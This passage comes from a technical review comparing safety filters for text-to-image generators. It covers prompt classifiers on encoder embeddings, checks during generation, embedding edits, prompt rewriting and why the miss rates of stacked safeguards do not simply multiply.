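The same study gives a reason to doubt that access to the generator's embeddings is enough. Wang, Chen and colleagues set each filter's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts. OpenAI's general text moderation service, which has no access to the generator, caught 49.7% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 34.9% for GuardT2I and 16.9% for Latent Guard. HiddenGuard caught 96.9%, but it had the advantage of being tested on data similar to its training data.

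An experiment could separate the two causes by crossing encoders with generators. Take two generators, each with its own encoder, and label every prompt by the images that each generator makes from it. Then train four filters of the same size, one for each combination of encoder and generator. If Aᵢⱼ is the accuracy of the filter that uses encoder i to predict the images of generator j, the effect of sharing is

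S = [(A₁₁ + A₂₂) − (A₁₂ + A₂₁)] / 2

Suppose filters that read Qwen3-4B embeddings are right for 84% of prompts on Z-Image-Turbo, which uses that encoder, and 80% on FLUX.2-klein, which uses Qwen3-8B. Filters that read Qwen3-8B embeddings are right for 85% on Z-Image-Turbo and 83% on FLUX.2-klein. The larger encoder is then 2 points better on average. Filters that share the generator's encoder average 83.5% and the others average 82.5%, so sharing adds 1 point. Each encoder and each generator counts once in both of these averages, so the 1 point doesn't come from one encoder being better in general or one generator's pictures being easier to predict.

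Alibaba's team already has images from five generators for the same prompts, so the experiment would mainly require training more small classifiers. Adding a large encoder that none of the generators uses would show whether an operator could get the same benefit without using the generator's own encoder. *SafeGuider* suggests that its filter can work this way, using CLIP to encode the prompt separately even if the generator doesn't use CLIP. If that works as well as the developers say, the quality of the encoder matters more than its connection to the generator.

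Sharing the encoder saves computation because the generator has to run it anyway. The filter gets the output of a model with billions of parameters with almost no extra computation, while an external filter of that size would require the operator to run a second large model on every prompt. Even if S turned out to be zero, using the generator's encoder could still be the way to get an accurate filter with the least computation.

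### What the filter inherits and what it cannot know

A filter that uses the generator's encoder also makes the encoder's mistakes. These shared mistakes often help the filter predict the picture, as with the overlooked "no" in "no blood" or a language the encoder handles badly. For example, a filter that uses Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder would probably flag fewer of Pladet's Dutch prompts than of the English ones, which would match the pictures.

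Labels based on the prompt's text can undo this advantage. An annotator marks "an operating theatre with no blood" as safe, so training pushes the filter to pass the prompt based on whatever trace of the "no" remains in the embedding. But that trace may not affect the image. If it doesn't, labels based on the images would train the filter to disregard it.

The mistakes a filter inherits from the generator's encoder matter more when the operator has rules about requests as well as pictures. A forbidden request in a language the encoder barely covers may look harmless in the embedding. The generator can't draw the requested picture, but the request still breaks the rule, and only a filter with a better encoder would detect it.

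A more serious difficulty is that the filter has no access to the image network, which determines v. *No Safe Dose* reports that fine-tuning a generator for style raised its risk without changing any text embeddings. A filter trained before the fine-tuning would have made the same decisions afterwards.

HunyuanImage-2.1 and Qwen-Image-2512 also differ in risk despite sharing most of their text encoder. The settings in *InGuard* partly allow for such differences. The system refuses a prompt outright at gore grade 2 or above on Qwen-Image-2512 and at grade 4 or above on HunyuanImage-2.1, and handles milder cases in other ways. A separate threshold can make a filter stricter or more lenient for one generator, but it can't change the order in which the filter ranks prompts.

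HiddenGuard may use information that the image network never receives. Wang, Chen and colleagues argue for using the attention heads because later steps in the encoder may obscure or discard some of the information in them. If a later step only obscures a detail, the heads make it easier to detect. But if the encoder discards it, the detail can't affect the picture, and a filter that reacts to it will raise false alarms. SafeGuider and InGuard can miss information that the image network does receive, because they read only the end marker's vector, and Stable Diffusion's image network uses 77 vectors for each prompt.

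**A filter for each generator.** A new encoder normally requires a new filter, but training one on text labels takes little compute. Latent Guard trained in about 30 minutes on a single graphics card. When Liu and colleagues retrained it for Stable Diffusion 2.1's encoder, its accuracy on synonyms of the training concepts was 80.1%, down from 82.8%. *SafeGuider* reused its existing filter for the CLIP encoder in FLUX.1, an earlier Black Forest Labs generator, and trained another for that model's T5 encoder.

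If the filter's labels are based on images, each new version of the generator would also need new images. The developer can keep using the old filter while collecting them, but its errors will probably change. Organisations that use someone else's generator through a paid service usually can't build such a filter, because the service returns images and not embeddings.

### Ordinary captions that the filters block

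Researchers often use COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, to test filters for false alarms. Almost any picture of a street, a meal or a pet is harmless under any policy, so nearly every caption a filter blocks is an error. Lee and colleagues took their test captions from COCO. Two other teams also used it and got very different results for GuardT2I.

| Filter | Lee and colleagues | *SafeGuider* | Wang, Chen and colleagues |
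|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 13.53% | Not tested | 14.03% |
| GuardT2I | 32.87% | 47.66% | 7.79% |
| *SafeGuider* | Not tested | 0.15% | Not tested |
| HiddenGuard | Not tested | Not tested | 0.85% |

The captions are probably not the reason for the spread, because a general text classifier used in both of the last two tests blocked similar shares of them, 35.1% and 35.3%. The threshold is a more likely cause. Wang, Chen and colleagues set each filter's threshold to get the best balance of errors on their training prompts, which would have given GuardT2I better results than a threshold chosen for other data. A block rate is therefore of little use for judging a filter without the share of unsafe prompts it catches at the same threshold.

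Latent Guard's rate is more consistent, and the length of its concept list may help explain it. The filter compares each caption with every concept, and one accidental match is enough for a block. If the matches were independent, a 0.025% chance of an accidental match per concept would lead a list of 578 concepts to block 13.5% of harmless captions. Shortening the list would reduce these errors, but the filter would miss more unsafe prompts, as the test with half the concepts showed.

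Latent Guard's false-alarm rate would be too high for many operators. In the test by Wang, Chen and colleagues, it caught 50.2% of unsafe prompts. If 100 of 10,000 prompts were unsafe, it would stop about 50 of them and block 1,389 harmless ones. Even if a miss were 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator would do better with no prompt filter. With the same mix of prompts, HiddenGuard would stop 97 unsafe ones and block 84 harmless ones.

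The low false-alarm rates for *SafeGuider* and HiddenGuard show that a filter can use embeddings without blocking many ordinary captions. *SafeGuider*'s 0.15% is about three captions in 2,000. But both filters learned what a harmless prompt looks like from photo captions or very similar text. Real users also write fragments, lists of styles, and requests for medical drawings or horror posters. *SafeGuider*'s harmless data includes a few sentences with alarming words, such as one about a medical training exercise, but COCO has too few of these to show how a filter treats them. *InGuard*'s false-alarm rates of 35% to 47%, on a set full of borderline prompts, suggest that the rate depends heavily on which prompts are tested.

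### When one model both judges and draws

The filter and the generator would share the most if a single multimodal model both checked the prompt and generated the image. OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, and InternVL-U is an open model for both understanding and generation. Before generating an image, such a model could predict whether the image would break the policy.

The usual training doesn't ensure that a model's answer about a prompt agrees with the picture it draws. The language loss rewards a correct continuation of a text, the image loss rewards a picture that matches its caption, and neither compares the answer with the picture. The same parameters can encode both the fact that "a desk without a lamp" has no lamp and a strong tendency to draw lamps on desks.

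The 2026 tests of negation by Gautam and colleagues suggest that this happens. Even the image models from OpenAI and Google drew objects only slightly less clearly when the prompt ruled them out. Language models from the same companies could easily explain what the prompts meant. But the researchers did not ask the image models to predict their own pictures, so the results are evidence of a general gap between understanding and drawing but don't measure how often one model contradicts itself.

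InternVL-U's result in *InGuard* also shows no special agreement. The classifier on its embeddings missed 4.9% of the prompts with unsafe images and flagged 37.8% of those with safe ones, similar to the results for HunyuanImage-2.1, whose encoder is a separate model. This evidence is also indirect, because the verdicts came from a small classifier trained on another model's labels, and InternVL-U itself might have classified the prompts more accurately.

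A direct test would be to ask the model for the probability that its image will break a written policy, have it generate 20 images, and have an outside judge score them. A second model of similar ability should make predictions about the same images. If the first model is only good at judging prompts, it will predict the other generator's images as well as its own. The formula for S also applies here, with models as judges in place of encoders. A positive value would mean that a model has information about its own image generation that an outside model lacks.

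The judge has to be separate from the model, because a model's verdicts on a prompt and the resulting image can agree and both be wrong. If the model doesn't recognise a certain kind of wound, it may pass a prompt that leads to one, draw it, and then approve the picture.

Developers could also train for agreement by generating images from many prompts, scoring them, and teaching the model to predict the scores. A unified model can produce as many of these examples as it needs. Developers would need to update the predictions whenever further training changed how the model draws, but they would be updating one model instead of keeping a separate filter matched to it.

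## Checking the image and altering the request

An operator can add safeguards that still help when the prompt filter makes a mistake. An image check runs an image judge on each picture and withholds any that break the policy. Other safeguards alter the request so that the generator draws something harmless, and the user gets a picture instead of a refusal.

### Checks on the finished image

The picture a generator makes depends on random noise as well as the prompt, so one prompt can produce both harmless and unsafe pictures. An image check can separate them because it examines the picture itself, whereas a prompt filter has to pass or block them all.

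Real image checks also make mistakes. *InGuard* tested an 89-million-parameter image classifier trained on labels from Qwen3.7-Plus. The table compares its errors with those of the prompt filter built on mE5. The last column gives the study's "disturbance rate", which appears to be the share of safe images that the check flagged.

| Generator | Misses, prompt filter | Misses, image check | False alarms, prompt filter | False alarms, image check |
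|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 2.5% | 4.6% | 39.1% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 4.8% | 4.1% | 37.6% | 6.9% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 5.2% | 8.7% | 47.1% | 5.7% |
| InternVL-U | 5.9% | 6.6% | 39.5% | 7.3% |

The image check raises far fewer false alarms than the filter, but it misses more unsafe pictures on three of the four generators. The filter's low miss rate is less impressive given that it flagged about two thirds of all the prompts in this test.

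An image check also adds another interpretation of the policy. *InGuard* labels a picture harmless if blur, low resolution or an obstruction makes its content unclear. A check trained on these labels may therefore pass a dim picture of a wound that a person would reject.

### Checks during generation

A check on the finished image runs only after the generator has done all its work. Flow matching allows an earlier check, because the latent and the predicted velocity together give an estimate of the final picture at every step. The training mixture described earlier is x_t = (1 − t)ε + tz, with noise ε, clean latent z and true velocity z − ε. Adding the remaining time multiplied by that velocity gives

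x_t + (1 − t)(z − ε) = z

In use, the network's predicted velocity v takes the place of the true one, and the result is an estimate of the latent at time 1:

x̂₁ = x_t + (1 − t)v

If one entry of the latent has a noise value of −1 and a clean value of 3, then at t = 0.4 the entry is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 3 = 0.6. The true velocity is 4, so the estimate of the clean value is 0.6 + 0.6 × 4 = 3. If the network predicts a velocity of 3.5 instead, the estimate is 2.7. The error in the estimate is the error in the velocity multiplied by 1 − t, so the same velocity error affects the estimate less as generation proceeds.

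Early estimates are also blurry, because many different pictures are compatible with a very noisy latent and the training loss leads the network to predict something close to their average. Large shapes emerge first. In an example from Z-Image-Turbo, the scene is recognisable by the third or fourth of nine steps, but a small bloodstain might not be.

The detector in *InGuard* classifies x̂₁ without decoding it to pixels. *InGuard* adapts an ordinary image classifier by replacing its first layer with one that accepts latents, then training it on photographs to produce the same internal features as the original classifier. The detector is then trained on labelled latents from the generator. Training on photographs helped most when labels were scarce. On Z-Image-Turbo, it raised the F1 score by 3.55 points with 5,000 labelled examples and by 0.82 points with 50,000.

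The check runs after 44% to 50% of the steps, depending on the generator. Its F1 score is 0.26 to 1.71 points lower than that of the check on finished images, so waiting for the finished image adds little accuracy on this test.

If the check stops a request, the generator skips at least half of its denoising steps. The check saves no steps on harmless requests, because the generator still has to finish them. If the check stops 1% of ordinary traffic, the operator saves only about 0.5% of all denoising steps and has to run the detector on every request that reaches the generator. An operator with enough computing power could also check the finished picture to catch details that appear late.

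Other projects differ mainly in what they extract from the unfinished picture. *FlowGuard* (2026) converts the latent into a rough image with a simple linear decoder, smooths it, and classifies it at a few early steps. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works with older models that predict noise. It trains a small network to score an estimate of the clean latent without decoding it. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) compares the network's internal activations with and without the prompt. Classifier-free guidance already computes both, so the comparison needs no extra pass, but the method has nothing to compare in a generator that runs without guidance.

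A company that buys images through a paid service can't use these methods or filters that read the generator's embeddings. It can check only the finished pictures.

### Removing unsafe directions from the embedding

A safeguard can also change the embedding before the image network receives it. Suppose the columns of a matrix C are the vectors of unwanted concepts such as "blood" and "corpse". The matrix

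P_C = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

extracts the part of any vector that lies along those concepts, and I − P_C, with I the identity matrix, keeps the rest.

If the single concept "blood" has the direction c = (0.6, 0.8) and a token has the vector h = (1, 0), their dot product is 0.6. The part of h along c is 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48), and removing it leaves (0.64, −0.48), which is at right angles to c. This is the intended effect if h stands for "wound", but if h stands for "ketchup", the word loses part of its meaning because its vector lies partly along the direction for "blood".

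Developers therefore try to edit only the risky words. *PurifyGen* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares each token with a list of unsafe concepts and a list of safe ones. It edits the tokens that are closer to the unsafe list and also moves them towards the safe one.

*InGuard* finds risky tokens in a flagged prompt by replacing them one at a time. After replacing token i, the system encodes the prompt again, averages the vectors and measures dᵢ, the length of the part of that average that lies outside the unwanted concepts. If dᵢ is unusually large, token i had probably been pulling the prompt towards those concepts. The token's score, rᵢ, is dᵢ divided by the average d for the other tokens.

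A hard rule would edit every token whose score exceeds a threshold 1 + α and leave the others alone, so a tiny difference in score could decide whether a word survives. The soft gate in *InGuard* blends the original vector hᵢ with an edited one, ĥᵢ:

γᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − 1 − α)/s))

new vector = (1 − γᵢ)hᵢ + γᵢĥᵢ

The number s sets how gradual the change is, and it can differ above and below the threshold. If α is 0.01 and s is 0.005 above the threshold and 0.01 below it, a token with a score of 1.011 gets 55% of the edited vector, and one with a score of 1.009 gets 48%.

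The gate also lets the edit affect words that aren't risky. On FLUX.2-klein the developers set α to 0, so a token with an average score of 1 gets half of the edited vector. A harmless prompt avoids this only if the prompt filter doesn't flag it, so the method still depends on the filter's accuracy.

*InGuard* compares the gate with SAFREE, an earlier method that uses a hard threshold. For flagged prompts, the middle columns give the share of unsafe images that became safe. The last two columns give the share of harmless requests that the filter had wrongly flagged and whose images no longer matched the prompt after editing.

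| Generator | Made safe, SAFREE | Made safe, soft gate | Altered, SAFREE | Altered, soft gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 49.2% | 67.0% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 46.7% | 55.9% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 21.4% | 29.9% | 8.6% | 7.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 58.2% | 67.6% | 10.0% | 4.9% |
| InternVL-U | 29.2% | 54.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% |

The soft gate does better on every generator, but it still leaves 32% to 70% of the unsafe generations unsafe, so it needs an image check after it. "Made safe" means only that the risk is gone, so a picture of an empty room would count as a success whatever the user had asked for. The differences in the last two columns are less certain, because the filter wrongly flags probably only one or two hundred harmless prompts per generator.

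An edit can also go wrong if it stops as soon as a text classifier passes the prompt. In *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adjust the riskiest token vectors step by step until a classifier no longer labels the prompt harmful. They acknowledge that the picture may still be harmful. A change can pass the classifier by exploiting a blind spot rather than removing the danger, so a pass is weak evidence that the picture is safe.

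Their second version learns a fixed suffix of 20 token vectors and uses an image classifier as well as the text classifier during training. On I2P with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a detector found 659 exposed body parts in the unprotected pictures, 43 after step-by-step editing and 38 with the suffix. The count includes armpits and feet, so it does not show how many pictures were prohibited.

### Rewriting the prompt and checking the picture

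The method of Lee and colleagues, prompt projection, rewrites the text and leaves both the embedding and the generator alone. The ideal version would replace a risky prompt with the most similar prompt whose risk is within the tolerance. Nobody can compute that, since it would mean generating many pictures for every possible prompt, so the researchers approximate it:

1. A language model proposes 16 small edits of the prompt.
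2. A language model gives each candidate a text score between 0 and 1 for how unsafe it seems.
3. The program keeps the candidate, or the current prompt, with the lowest value of J = angle + 20 × max(0, text score − τ). The angle is between the sentence embeddings of the candidate and the original prompt, in radians.
4. The search repeats up to three times and stops early once the text score is at most τ.
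5. The generator draws a picture, and a safeguard model that handles images accepts it if its unsafety score is at most τ. Otherwise the process starts again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

With τ at 0.05, an edit at an angle of 0.3 with a text score of 0.15 has J = 0.3 + 20 × 0.10 = 2.3. A more drastic edit at an angle of 0.8 with a score of 0.04 has J = 0.8, so the program ranks it higher. A prompt that already seems safe has J = 0, because its angle from itself is 0 and it has no penalty. No edit can have a lower J, so the program leaves the prompt unchanged.

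On Stable Diffusion 1.5, detectors separate from the safeguard model flagged 51% of the pictures generated from the original CoProV2 prompts and 4% of those from the altered prompts. On I2P, the share fell from 36% to 6%. The safeguard model left 97.7% of 3,000 everyday COCO captions unchanged apart from capital letters and spacing, compared with 25.9% for an earlier rewriting method. But these captions are an easy test, as they were for the prompt filters.

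Lee and colleagues report that guiding the search with the text score, instead of judging a picture for every candidate, cut the average time per request on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 1.93 to 0.38 seconds. A poor text score can waste attempts or distort the wording, but it cannot get a picture accepted. The share of flagged CoProV2 pictures also depended on the size of the language model, falling from 12% with the smallest Qwen2.5 model to as little as 2% with larger ones.

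The search only approximates a true projection, which would leave its own output unchanged. A second run changed about 22% of the rewritten prompts. If every attempt fails the image check, the published algorithm still returns the last picture, though a cautious operator would refuse the request. If the unsafe content is the whole point of the request, the substitute may be of no use to the user.

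When a prompt filter flags a harmless prompt by mistake, rewriting the prompt is usually better than blocking it, because the user gets a slightly different picture instead of none.

### How far the pictures have to change

Lee and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much any safeguard must change a generator's pictures. Let G* be the original generator and G the complete system with its safeguards, and let u(G | p) be the average unsafety score of what G returns for prompt p. The total variation distance between two probability distributions P and Q over images is

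TV(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|

where the supremum (the least upper bound) runs over all sets of images A. The distance is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they never produce the same picture. The theorem is that, for every prompt p,

u(G | p) ≥ u(G* | p) − TV(G(· | p), G*(· | p))

The proof is short:

1. Because the score U lies between 0 and 1, its average equals the area under the curve of exceedance probabilities: E[U] = ∫₀¹ P(U ≥ s) ds.
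2. For each s, the images with U ≥ s form a set. The probabilities that G and G* give to that set differ by at most TV.
3. The difference between the two averages is therefore at most ∫₀¹ TV ds = TV. Hence u(G* | p) − u(G | p) ≤ TV, which rearranges to the theorem.

The same inequality holds for averages over a set of prompts. If U is the detectors' yes-or-no verdict, any safeguard that achieves the fall from 0.51 to 0.04 on CoProV2 must shift the distributions from the original by an average of at least 0.51 − 0.04 = 0.47.

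The limit applies to each prompt separately, so the theorem does not imply that safety has to worsen the results of harmless requests. If the original generator never draws anything unsafe for a prompt, u(G* | p) is 0 and the theorem requires no change. The 0.47 is an average over prompts written to be harmful. If such prompts made up 1% of an operator's traffic and the system did not alter the rest, the average shift over all traffic could be as small as 0.0047.

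Lee and colleagues find that existing methods that reduce flagged pictures more also tend to change pictures from everyday captions more. This tradeoff comes from how those methods work, since many of them alter the generator for every prompt. Lee and colleagues' own method had the lowest share of flagged pictures and barely changed the everyday ones.

A perfect image check would reach the limit. For a prompt with a risk of 0.3, the check could discard each unsafe picture and have the generator draw again. The harmless pictures would keep their relative frequencies, and the shift would be 0.3. Blocking the prompt gives a shift of 1, because the user never receives the original pictures. Rewriting can also come close to 1 if the new prompt leads to entirely different pictures.

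Redrawing is riskier with an imperfect check. Suppose the check misses 5% of unsafe pictures and raises no false alarms. If the system redraws until a picture passes, the share of released pictures that are unsafe is

0.05u / (0.05u + 1 − u)

which is 2% for a prompt with a risk of 0.3 but 31% for one with a risk of 0.9. A system that refused after the first failed check would release an unsafe picture for only 4.5% of requests with the riskier prompt. It makes sense to lower the risk by rewriting before redrawing, as prompt projection does, and to limit the number of attempts.

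Total variation also measures only how often the pictures differ, not how much the difference matters to the user. Replacing a bloody operating theatre with a clean one can count as large a shift as replacing it with a beach.

### Side effects

When a safeguard steers pictures away from several kinds of content at once, the corrections can interfere with one another. *When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied this mainly with Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD). At each denoising step, SLD makes an extra noise estimate for a text that lists unwanted concepts and steers the latent away from those concepts. The experiments used 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and varied the list of concepts. The table gives the share of harmful pictures.

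| Concepts on the list | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| All categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

A list that matched the prompt nearly eliminated sexual pictures, but a list of every category left almost half. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the directions for different categories partly cancelling out. If steering away from sexual content means moving along (1, 0) and steering away from another category means moving along (−0.6, 0.8), the average is (0.2, 0.4), which keeps only a fifth of the movement away from sexual content.

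The rise in harmful pictures from 67.2% to 72.4% with the "hate" list is less certain, because it did not recur on Stable Diffusion 3. There, 51.0% of pictures were harmful without a safeguard and 50.2% with that list. Combining the lists weakened the safeguard on this model too, with 7.8% of pictures harmful when using the matching list and 18.2% when using the list for all categories.

The supplement to *When Safety Collides* reports the same pattern for SAFREE, which edits embeddings. The share of harmful pictures from sexual prompts fell to 32.6% with the matching concepts but only to 63.0% with all of them. Cancellation is a less convincing explanation here because, if every concept has its own column in C, adding columns can only increase what I − P_C removes. But SAFREE edits only tokens that stand out, and perhaps fewer do against a long list of unrelated concepts.

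Xiang and colleagues solve part of the problem by computing a direction for each category at every step and using only the one closest to the prompt's own direction. On a larger set of prompts, this lowered the share of harmful pictures from 25.2% to 9.8% with SLD, but only from 41.5% to 37.5% with SAFREE. With SLD, the method also needs a noise estimate for each of seven categories at every step. If a prompt combines nudity with gore, the method guards against only one of them at a time.

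Another side effect is loss of detail in harmless pictures. Most studies check for it with FID, the comparison of image statistics mentioned earlier, and CLIPScore, which is based on the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for a picture and its prompt. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tested existing safeguards with TIFA, which checks whether each object, attribute, number and relation in the prompt appears in the picture. It found substantial losses in models whose FID and CLIPScore results had shown almost no damage.

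CLIP's weakness with spatial relations makes this plausible, since a score based on CLIP would barely change if a cup moved from the left of a plate to the right. FID doesn't use the prompts at all. Prompt projection has stronger evidence on this point than its FID and CLIPScore, because an unchanged caption sent to an unchanged generator gives the same distribution of pictures.

### Why error rates do not simply multiply

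Suppose a prompt filter misses 10% of unsafe cases and an image check misses 5%. It is tempting to multiply these and expect the pair to miss 0.5%. The correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(check misses | filter misses)

The second factor is 5% only if the image check does as well on the filter's misses as on everything else. If it fails on half of those misses, the pair misses 10% × 50% = 5%, the same as the image check alone, so the filter adds no safety.

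The two layers are likely to make the same mistakes when the same model labels the training data for both, or when the same borderline scenes are hard for both. In OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in ordinary mode, the prompt checks missed 22.8% of prohibited images and the image check missed 12.7%. Together they would miss 2.9% if their errors were independent, but the actual share could be anything up to 12.7%.

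The tables in *InGuard* provide the data to compare two figures for the conventional pair, the mE5 filter followed by a check of the finished image. The middle column shows the product of the miss rates given earlier. The last column shows the share of requests that still ended in an unsafe picture, divided by the share that did so without safeguards.

| Generator | Misses if errors were independent | Misses with both layers |
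|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 0.4% | 6.9% |
| InternVL-U | 0.4% | 4.1% |

The prompt filter and the image check together miss more than ten times as many unsafe cases as multiplying their separate miss rates would predict. Shared mistakes can't be the only reason, because on Z-Image-Turbo the pair missed 3.7%, while the filter alone would have missed 2.5%. That would be impossible if the system acted on everything the filter flagged. The published thresholds suggest that it blocked prompts for sexual content and gore but left protected characters entirely to the image check, so the filter couldn't make up for the image check's misses there.

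### InGuard as a complete system

The complete *InGuard* system blocks the most severe prompts outright, applies the soft gate to milder ones and runs the mid-generation check on everything that reaches the generator. On its 10,000 test prompts, 97.9% to 98.8% of requests ended safely, depending on the generator, compared with 44.3% to 56.7% without safeguards. The conventional pair was about as safe, at 97.0% to 98.8%, but it blocked or altered 9.3% to 10.6% of harmless requests, compared with 2.6% to 4.5% for InGuard.

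Alibaba's team built the test prompts and trained the classifiers on data produced by the same process. As in the Latent Guard tests, the safety rate counts a blocked request as safe. The test covers only sexual content, gore and five protected characters.

The rate for harmless requests also excludes prompts with risky wording that would have produced a safe picture. On Z-Image-Turbo, the mid-generation detector alone had a disturbance rate of 9.4%, but the whole system disturbed only 2.6% of harmless requests. Most of the detector's false alarms were therefore probably on prompts that the 2.6% figure excludes.

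The two systems also used different thresholds. The conventional filter blocked sexual content at grade 3 and above, while InGuard blocked it only at grade 5 and tried to edit the rest. Some of the conventional system's disturbance may come from its stricter threshold rather than its position outside the generator.

With the image check but no strict prompt filter, an estimated 96.2% to 97.9% of requests would have ended safely on the four generators with complete figures, only 0.4 to 1.3 points fewer than with the filter. This estimate, based on the published figures, applies the image check's miss rate to the unsafe pictures that each generator made without safeguards. The filter wrongly flagged 8.0% of prompts labelled harmless, which accounts for most of the 9.3% to 10.6% disturbance. An operator with the conventional design could probably avoid much of that disturbance by raising the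 filter's thresholds and relying more on the image check, but would generate more pictures that nobody receives.
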